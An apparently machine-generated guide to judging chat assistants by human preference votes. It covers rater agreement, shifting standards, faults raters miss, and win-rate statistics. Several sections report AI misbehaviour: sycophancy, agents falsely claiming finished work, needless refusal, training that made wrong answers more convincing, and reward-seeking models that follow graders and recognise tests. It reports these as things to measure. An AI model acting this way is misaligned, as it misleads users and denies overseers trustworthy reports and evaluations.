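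The evaluator also has to decide how many people will judge each pair. Arena normally gets one vote per conversation. Sencar and colleagues used three raters, and in *Too Good to Be Real?* all 100 raters judged all 400 pairs on two questions, for a total of 80,000 verdicts. If the shop can afford 1,500 verdicts and only wants an overall win rate, it will usually do better with one rater on each of 1,500 messages than with three raters on each of 500, because a new message tends to add more information than another opinion on an old one. But with only one rater per message, it can't measure how much its raters agree. A sensible compromise is to use one rater for most messages and several for a random subset, and to account for the repeated judgments when calculating the win rate.

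Some raters click through without reading. HUMAINE used a small language model to detect one-word messages and pasted text during chats and to warn the participants who sent them. The researchers removed anyone who got three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. Asking for a written reason with each verdict can also keep raters attentive. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) found that this made verdicts more accurate, although its raters were comparing videos of robots.

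Arena can't supervise its visitors, so Chiang and colleagues developed a statistical test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 visitors who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary ones. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 bad voters.

Casu and colleagues excluded one of their six raters, who agreed with the others 49% of the time, while the other five agreed with each other 56% of the time. Excluding raters for low agreement is risky because it can remove someone with unusual taste as easily as someone careless. When they checked their main ranking with all six raters included, the same automatic judge came first.

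Finally, the evaluator should keep every rater's verdict, along with a code for the rater, the time, and the side each answer appeared on. If two of three raters prefer the new version on every message, a record of only the majority verdicts will show it winning 100% of the time, although a third of the votes went the other way. Full records also help other researchers. Because HUMAINE recorded voters' backgrounds, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could use a later version of its data, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, to study how preferences differed between ethnic and political groups.

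### InstructGPT's held-out raters

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% (±3) of comparisons, and in 71% (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to help it follow instructions. But the people who judged the models had also produced the training data, so InstructGPT might just have learned what those 40 contractors liked.

To test whether other people shared their raters' preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time for the group left out of training and 72.4% for the groups included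 in it. One group's preferences therefore carried over well to another. But the researchers hired all the raters through the same two companies, so the results don't show how well the preferences would carry over to people who don't do this kind of work.

The original raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Oddly, the held-out raters, who were not screened, agreed more often, at 77.3%. This is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill, since people who apply the same crude rule, such as always picking the longer answer, will agree very often.

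### Volunteers, paid panels and professionals

Evaluators today draw on volunteers, paid panels or professionals, and some recent examples differ enormously in scale.

| | Arena, to January 2024 | HUMAINE | Sencar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | about 90,000 visitors | 23,404 paid participants | 3 senior scholars |
| Verdicts | about 240,000 | 119,890 | 1,350 |
| Source of prompts | the visitors | the participants | the scholars |
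| Raters per pair of answers | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Volunteers cost little and bring their own questions. Arena has grown many times larger since its early figures were reported. But its visitors aren't typical users, and they take less care than experts. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students serve as experts and rejudge a sample of Arena's comparisons, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The visitors agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of comparisons and 90% in the other.

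The visitors' mistakes made the gap between models look smaller. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of comparisons according to the visitors, and in 89.4% and 86.9% according to the two experts. If the experts' average of about 88% is right, and visitors pick the wrong side by accident in a share e of their votes, then GPT-4-Turbo's measured win rate is

88(1 − e) + 12e = 88 − 76e

in per cent. This comes to 81.2 when e is about 9%. Accidental errors like these move every win rate towards 50% without changing which model is ahead. Errors that favour one kind of answer, such as a confident one, can change it.

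A paid panel lets the evaluator choose who takes part. HUMAINE recruited people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, paid them £9 an hour, and weighted the results to match the census. Participants chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall.

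Rankings varied most by age. The ranking within an age group differed from the overall ranking by an average of 2.8 places per model, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of this variation may come from different prompts rather than different tastes, since participants picked their own topics. Census weights also can't correct for differences between people who sign up for paid online studies and those who never would.

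Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, launched in 2025, falls between a volunteer site and a paid panel. It collects votes from the company's own contributors as they use chat models, and readers can look up separate rankings by traits such as age, language or profession.

Professionals are the natural judges when the quality of an answer depends on specialist knowledge. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), which covers 44 occupations, professionals compare a model's finished work with that of a human in their own occupation, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Later models have scored far higher. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model could reach 50% by tying half the comparisons and losing the rest.

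Sencar and colleagues had three scholars judge the models. These scholars had led the teams that wrote the training data, and each had written 50 of the 150 test prompts. They were as well placed as anyone to apply their standard, but they were not independent of the work they were testing. To reduce this problem, the researchers hid which model was which and had all three scholars judge the answers to every prompt.

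### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because people agree by luck more often when they have fewer options or use one option most of the time. Kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them to items at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

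For example, two of the shop's raters judge the same 100 pairs and give the same verdict on 61.

| | New version better | Old version better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Rater 2 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Their chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35, so

κ = (0.61 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.40

The raters' agreement was 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a kappa of 0.40. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would give a similar kappa, 0.45, if they had only two options and used them equally often.

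Fleiss' kappa measures how much three or more raters agree beyond chance. Sencar and colleagues had judges compare each pair of three models: a baseline, a second model that also trained on expert-written answers, and a third that trained on both those answers and the experts' preferences. Overall kappa was only 0.142, yet the judges clearly preferred the second model to the baseline. They favored the second model in 51.3% of verdicts and the baseline in 14.4%, and the rest were ties or cases where both failed.

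These results are compatible because kappa depends on whether raters agree about individual prompts. In the comparison with the clear winner, kappa was 0.183. Given how often the scholars chose each of the four options, two of them would give the same verdict by chance on 34% of prompts, so this kappa corresponds to agreement on about 46%. All three favoured the new model overall, but often on different prompts. In an extreme case, each scholar could pick the new model on a random half of the prompts and the baseline on a random seventh. Kappa would then be about zero, even though all three favoured the new model by a wide margin.

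The lowest kappa, 0.036, came from the comparison between the two new models. The model with extra preference training won 28.0% of verdicts and lost 20.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scholars disagreed widely, even about whether the answers differed in quality, and the data give little reason to prefer either model.

Ties cause much of the disagreement between raters. Casu and colleagues had people compare 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Among the five raters they kept, 63% of disagreements were cases where one rater chose a tie and the other picked a winner. When both raters picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. These raters mostly agreed about which answer was better, but differed about how large a gap had to be to report it. *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of Arena conversations about images, shows a similar pattern. Experts agreed with one another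 77% of the time when the researchers excluded ties and 59% when they included them. Visitors and experts agreed 72% of the time without ties and 56% with them.

Clearer instructions about when to call a tie might remove some of this disagreement. For the disagreement that remains, it helps to report agreement both with and without ties. Casu and colleagues also use a weighted kappa, which counts half an agreement when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and none when they pick opposite winners.

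Kappa can also be very low when raters agree about almost everything. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two people checked whether each of 200 pairs of test situations was properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Because the first person accepted everything, they would have agreed on 99.5% whichever pair the other rejected. Chance agreement therefore equals observed agreement, and kappa is exactly 0.

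On another question, the same two people accepted 397 and 394 of 400 items, and never rejected the same one. They agreed on 97.75% of items, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. On a third question, where the two answers were roughly equally common, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

When raters reject very few items, a kappa of zero doesn't mean they were guessing, because the data can't show whether they would agree on what to reject. Readers need the raw agreement and how often raters used each option, as well as kappa. If the rare cases matter, as they would for a shop looking for wrong refund promises, the evaluator should add more items likely to contain them.

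### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

Low agreement can come from mistakes, from differences in what people want, or from answers so similar that raters choose almost at random. Chiang and colleagues looked at examples of the first two. Their experts disagreed with each other mostly because the prompt had no single right answer and either reply was defensible. Visitors disagreed with experts somewhat more often than experts disagreed with each other, and most of the extra disagreement came from visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. More time and better instructions can reduce such mistakes, but they can't settle whether a worried customer should get a brisk answer or a warm one.

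*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tries to distinguish differences in taste from careless judgments. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each pairing a story by a model trained to reason at length with one by a model without that training. They chose the better story overall and on five criteria, including empathy and narrative complexity, and could not declare a tie. Pairs of readers agreed on the better story overall only 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure closely related to kappa, averaged 0.070 across all six questions.

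The researchers argue that the readers' disagreement reflected real differences in taste. The readers' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and their pace was steady. Leaving out any one reader moved the overall result by at most 4.1 points. For six of the seven, at least one criterion matched their overall choices well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, though the criterion varied by reader. Some seemed to care most about engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to nearly every criterion. All seven also agreed on three of the pairs.

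Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven people choosing by coin flip would all agree on about one pair in 60, so three unanimous pairs is not many. A reader who picked a favourite story on a whim and then ticked the criteria to match would also look consistent.

The readers' overall leanings are more convincing. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another chose it 36.7% of the time. If readers had picked at random, nearly all would have chosen it between 37% and 63% of the time, so at least the first reader had a definite preference. Some of the other disagreement may be indifference, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a forced choice can record a preference where the reader has none.

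To test whether raters have settled preferences, an evaluator can show them some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the sides swapped. A rater with a settled preference will mostly choose the same answers again, unlike one who was guessing. Asking for reasons also helps, because a rater who overlooked a false statement may change their mind when shown it. When raters disagree because of taste, the evaluator should report how the votes were split and how groups differed. If seven raters split four to three, replacing one of them could reverse the majority.

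### When raters' standards rise

Raters can also change over time. People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes the developer has changed it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether the people judging it have instead become harder to please.

They used Arena's public voting records from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed. These were either dated versions that a company promised to leave alone or models whose parameters were public and fixed. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. The researchers then fitted

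chance of "both are bad" = a level for each pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own baseline, so β measures how verdicts on the same two models changed. It can't rise just because weaker models were paired more often in some months.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of these votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The rise also appears without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

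However, visitors did not change their minds about which model was better. Almost all the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. The stronger model won about two thirds of the decisive votes. In 2024 that share changed by 0.00 points per month, with a standard error of 0.13. Added up over that year's seven and a half months of data, any change was smaller than 2 points in either direction, at 95% confidence. In the same months "both are bad" gained roughly 14 points. The stronger model's share had dropped in 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and it settled only at the end of that year.

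A simple model accounts for the difference. A visitor has a minimum standard, votes "both are bad" if neither answer meets it, and otherwise picks the better answer. If two answers deserve a 6 and a 5 out of 10, a visitor whose minimum is 5 will vote for the first, and one whose minimum is 7 will reject both, though they may still think the first is better. Choosing between two answers on the screen doesn't require remembering a standard, so what else the person has seen should affect that choice less.

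Chen and colleagues looked for other explanations for the rise. To check whether visitors had started asking harder questions, they adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation. This only reduced the rise to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy, single-turn prompts in English. To check whether companies had quietly changed how they served a supposedly fixed model, they looked at models whose answers had stayed about the same length and found a rise of 1.16. Adjusting for changes to Arena's web page gave between 1.03 and 2.61, depending on the method. The estimate was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in 27.

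That analysis covered only prompts that recur very often, which are the closest thing to repeating the same question. Its estimate was 1.61, but with a standard error of 0.96. The records contain no prompt text, so the study can't rule out that questions became harder in ways its labels don't capture.

The strongest evidence comes from following individual voters, because the average verdict would also become harsher if sceptics replaced enthusiasts. The researchers therefore gave each voter a separate level in the formula, as they had done for each pair, so that β reflected only changes within the same voter. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. They then compared the same voter on the same pair of models at least a month apart. Only 11,642 votes qualified, but the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68. Each "voter"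 is a scrambled network address, so some will be households or offices with several people.

The chance that a new voter rejected both answers in their first recorded vote also rose, by 1.25 percentage points per month. New voters can't have learned this by voting on Arena, so they probably became harsher from using better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison made no difference, which suggests that standards rise with long experience. It is unclear whether people came to demand more or just got better at spotting flaws, since either would produce the same votes.

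Across all models on Arena, a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so someone tracking only that share would have missed the improvement.

Evaluators can correct for changes in voting over time by keeping some unchanged models in the test as references. Chen and colleagues took 18 fixed models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points, and four models still had a significant trend, one of them downwards.

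The shop could likewise keep an old version of its assistant running. If raters find 15% of the assistant's answers unacceptable in January and 22% in June, while rejections of the old version rise from 18% to 24%, then six of the seven points probably come from stricter raters and only one from the assistant. Saving a set of questions and answers for raters to judge each time would be a more controlled comparison, because the questions couldn't change either. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking raters both which answer in a pair is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a change in standards can't hide a preference.

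The shop should also keep the uncorrected figure of 22%. If its customers now expect more, that is the share of answers in June that would disappoint them, and the correction shows only that most of the increase didn't come from a change in the assistant.

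## What human raters miss

Raters can agree with one another and apply a consistent standard but still prefer the worse answer, because some faults are hard to see. When a shop's chatbot answers a question about returns, a rater can tell at once whether the reply is friendly. To check whether it gives the right deadline, the rater has to look up the policy, and few raters will do that for every answer they judge.

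### Confident answers hide errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines which faults overall ratings reflect. One group of paid raters graded 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the grade.

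Refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall rating the most. Getting a fact wrong or misrepresenting material the user had supplied lowered it much less. People may mind refusals more, but they also find them far easier to spot. Raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors.

Asking raters about accuracy separately only partly solves the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected the rest of their ratings.

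In a further experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. They also carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The paid raters missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

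Answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality grades, with a correlation of 0.68. That figure alone doesn't show that tone earned the grades, since good answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing and could recognise a confident answer. The models are also from 2023. Still, an evaluator can't assume that style control corrects for assertiveness, because a confident sentence can be as short and plain as a doubtful one.

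### When wrong answers become more convincing

If raters reward confidence, training on their choices could teach a model to be persuasive when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with answer keys so they could compare raters' verdicts with the truth.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the average one, at about 5,000 tokens, is too long to read in that time. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests. The 35 readers and 10 student programmers earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement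 learning.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

| | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
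|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. Training barely improved the models' accuracy. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In programming, the original model's faulty programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's faulty programs could pass all of them. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

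Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast serious doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. The model in training received only the start of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. It ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

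Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward. They used a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. Without the full text, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference.

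Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, since human judges also work with incomplete information. This is not very persuasive, because their own raters could at least look things up in the passage. But the correction covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining mistakes would be. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that people short of time can become worse at judging a model after it has been trained. It is poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, or that the effect is this large.

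Even if mistakes become more convincing, users may see fewer of them. In the first column, the share of wrong answers that raters accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%. If half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, raters accept about 23 wrong answers per 100 answers before training and 35 after. But if training also raises accuracy to 72%, only 28 answers per 100 are wrong, and raters accept about 20 of them. An evaluator should therefore report both how often the model is wrong and how often people catch its mistakes.

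### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's release checks. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

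Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results on behaviour generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons, and data on how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

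The only warning came from the experts who try out each model by hand. Some told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite their unease, and has since called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked like an improvement when tested separately. One was the new reward based on users' clicks, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

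A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because if people like being flattered, more votes only make the flattering model's lead more certain.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some models first to volunteers who would give detailed feedback, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

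The account has no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how many testers objected. Testers probably feel vague unease before many harmless releases too. The sycophancy test is the most useful of these changes because it turns that unease, which managers can overrule, into a result they have to explain.

### When preference is the right measure

For some qualities, raters' preferences can't be wrong because they are what the evaluation is meant to measure. NVIDIA's *Arena*, the documentation for a voting tool separate from the public site, recommends human votes for subjective questions, such as which of two captions reads better. If the shop wants to know how customers react to a brisk reply and they find it cold, an expert who calls it efficient hasn't corrected them. A panel of tone specialists would measure that reaction less well than the customers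 themselves.

Overall preferences do reflect some faults. Six of the ten kinds of error that Hosking and colleagues studied lowered the overall grade, and most of the others were too rare to show any effect.

A rater can say whether advice looks useful, but the person who follows it finds out later whether it worked. A shop that uses a model to answer customers could ask them again after a week whether the advice helped, or count how many wrote in a second time about the same problem.

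Evaluators can tell a rater's mistake from a difference in taste by asking what would change the rater's mind. Most customers who voted for the friendlier of two replies would change their vote if they learned that it gave the wrong returns deadline, but few would do so because a writing teacher disliked its style. When new facts would change the vote, the evaluator should check those facts directly.

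### Tests to run alongside

An evaluator should run these checks, like the preference test itself, on the model just before and just after training.

To check factual accuracy, a checker can split each answer into separate claims and look each one up, which for the shop means checking its written policies. The evaluator should report the number of claims as well as the share that are false, because a vague answer can avoid mistakes by claiming very little. Where questions have short answers, the score can also penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing when a model declines to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model at the time, but its net score of 20 put it third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. That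 score means it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%.

Testing for sycophancy requires pairs of prompts that differ only in what the user claims to believe. Suppose an assistant gives the right returns deadline for 90 of 100 neutral questions. If the customer then insists on a wrong deadline in each case and only 72 of those 90 answers stay right, the assistant has abandoned 20% of its correct answers. The test also needs customers who state the right deadline, because otherwise an assistant that contradicts every customer would get a perfect score.

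A sycophancy test should include a customer who repeats a wrong claim after the assistant has corrected it, because one objection may not be enough to reveal the problem. Arena analyzed sessions in which agents work on visitors' tasks and found that agents sometimes push back against users but rarely hold their position, which it calls "bluster". A related test, MASK, which is described in AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, measures how easily pressure leads a model to give answers it has reason to think false.

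The easiest way to measure needless refusal is to count how often a model turns down harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Raters penalize refusals heavily, but ordinary prompt sets contain few requests of this kind, so a preference test may never reveal the problem. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, just telling models to be cautious and uncertain raised the share of reasonable requests the models refused from 3.5% to 24%.

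A safety test uses requests that the model should refuse. On December 3, 2026, Arena published its first safety ranking for agents (described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, 2026). Arena picked 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models, in an environment cut off from the internet, and had other models grade the results. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

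Repeating the requests made a considerable difference. The average agent complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of them. If every run had carried the same independent 15% risk, the figure would have been

1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

so the failures must cluster on certain requests, and a developer who finds those can look for what they have in common. Grading only the final message would also have missed a good deal. In 29.5% of cases, the agent ended by refusing but had already taken some action first. Arena calls the ranking a preview, and it doesn't yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

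The evaluator should always report safety and needless refusal together, because a model that refuses everything does perfectly on the first and is useless.

Variety is invisible in a pairwise comparison, where each rater sees one answer from each model. A thousand customers could all receive the same gift suggestion, and each might think it a good one. To measure variety, the evaluator sends the same open request many times and works out how often two answers match:

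chance of a match = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

where each p is the share of answers that make a given suggestion. If the assistant recommends one toy 80% of the time and two others 10% each, the chance is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. With three equally common suggestions it would be 0.33. Counting answers can reveal deeper faults as well. It was the run of identical letters, 98% A or 98% B, that led Chandna and colleagues to search the code of the reading experiment.

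For calibration, the evaluator asks the model how sure it is of each answer and compares this with how often it is right. AI Safety Newsletter describes a version that uses the difficult academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. A common summary groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group. If the assistant says "90% sure" for 60 answers and gets 75% of them right, and says "60% sure" for 40 and gets 55% right, the error is

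0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points

A low calibration error isn't enough to make an assistant's confidence useful. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always says "70% sure" has no calibration error, but a shop using it can't tell from its confidence which replies a person should check. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* therefore measures separately whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The tracker also shows that agents differ greatly in how sensitive they are to superficial rewording of their instructions, which is a good reason to ask each question in more than one way.

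### Agents that misreport their work

Users often see an agent's finished work but not the steps that led to it, so an agent can misreport what it did without the user noticing. Arena now lists an Alignment Index among its leaderboards, separately from its ranking of agents.

False claims of completion are a particular problem for tests based on approval, because a user who believes one will probably click "approve". Arena analyzed agent sessions and found that agents usually cover every part of a request that has several, and that when they fail, they typically leave one part unfinished. Less often, an agent that could have pointed out the gap presents the work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". Three of the five signals in Arena's original agent ranking depended on users' reactions: clicks on approve and disapprove buttons, praise and complaints in their messages, and whether they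 accepted a correction.

To catch an agent making false claims about its work, an evaluator has to compare its closing message with the record of what it did. If the agent says that all the tests pass, the log should show that it ran them. The evaluator also needs to check enough sessions. An agent that makes a false claim in 2% of sessions has a 36% chance of making none in a sample of 50, and about a 5% chance in a sample of 150.

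### Graders that the model can anticipate

A model may do well on any of these tests because it has learned to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that follows the developers' intentions, so evaluators can't tell them apart by an ordinary score.

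To distinguish reward-seeking from following developers' wishes, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model guided only by its developers' wishes should follow the leadership's preference in both cases. The more its behaviour follows the grader's preference, the more reward-seeking it is.

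They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had any of the invented documents, so it may have been acting all along as if finishing was what counted.

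The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, with trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. A version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

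These aren't the models that people use, and the invented documents had side effects. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies of one model is still a strong design. The late version of o3 could score very well or very badly on an honesty test, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. A good result from a grader whose preferences are well known is therefore weak evidence about how the model will act when no grader is present, or when it expects a different one.

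Telling a model that the grader and the user want different things is an unreliable way to check which one it sides with. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that recognised such a conflict as a test and sided with the user for that reason. Their method requires retraining the model, which outsiders can do only when its weights are public. The shop can check more cheaply by comparing the refunds its assistant promised with what its policy allowed, using records of ordinary conversations that weren't collected as a test.

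## Turning votes into scores

Suppose the shop's raters preferred the new version of its assistant on 275 of the 500 messages and the old version on 225. The new version's win rate is 55%. Before acting on this result, the shop needs to know how much the win rate might have changed with a different 500 messages.

### Win rates and sample size

If the votes are independent, the standard error of a win rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is

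SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n the number of votes. For the shop this comes to 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 50.6% to 59.4%. The new version is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

When ties count as half a win, this formula overstates the standard error because it assumes that every vote is worth either 0 or 1. The evaluator should instead divide the standard deviation of the recorded values by √n. For example, 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties give a win rate of 60%. The formula puts the standard error at 4.9 points, but using the standard deviation of the recorded values gives 3.0 points.

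It is best to settle the number of votes before collecting any. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test wrongly finds a difference between two equal models 5% of the time, and finds a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. If d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

votes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote between evenly matched models. For a true win rate of 52%, d is 0.02 and n is 4,900.

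| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes. With only 500 votes, the shop would detect a true win rate of 52% about one time in seven, so it could conclude very little from failing to find a difference.

Three votes on one prompt don't count as three independent votes. If the new version gives the wrong returns deadline in one answer, all three raters may vote against it for that reason, and the last two votes add little to the first. Let ρ be the correlation between two votes on the same prompt, m the number of votes per prompt, and σ² the variance of a single vote. The variance of the average of the m votes is

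(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

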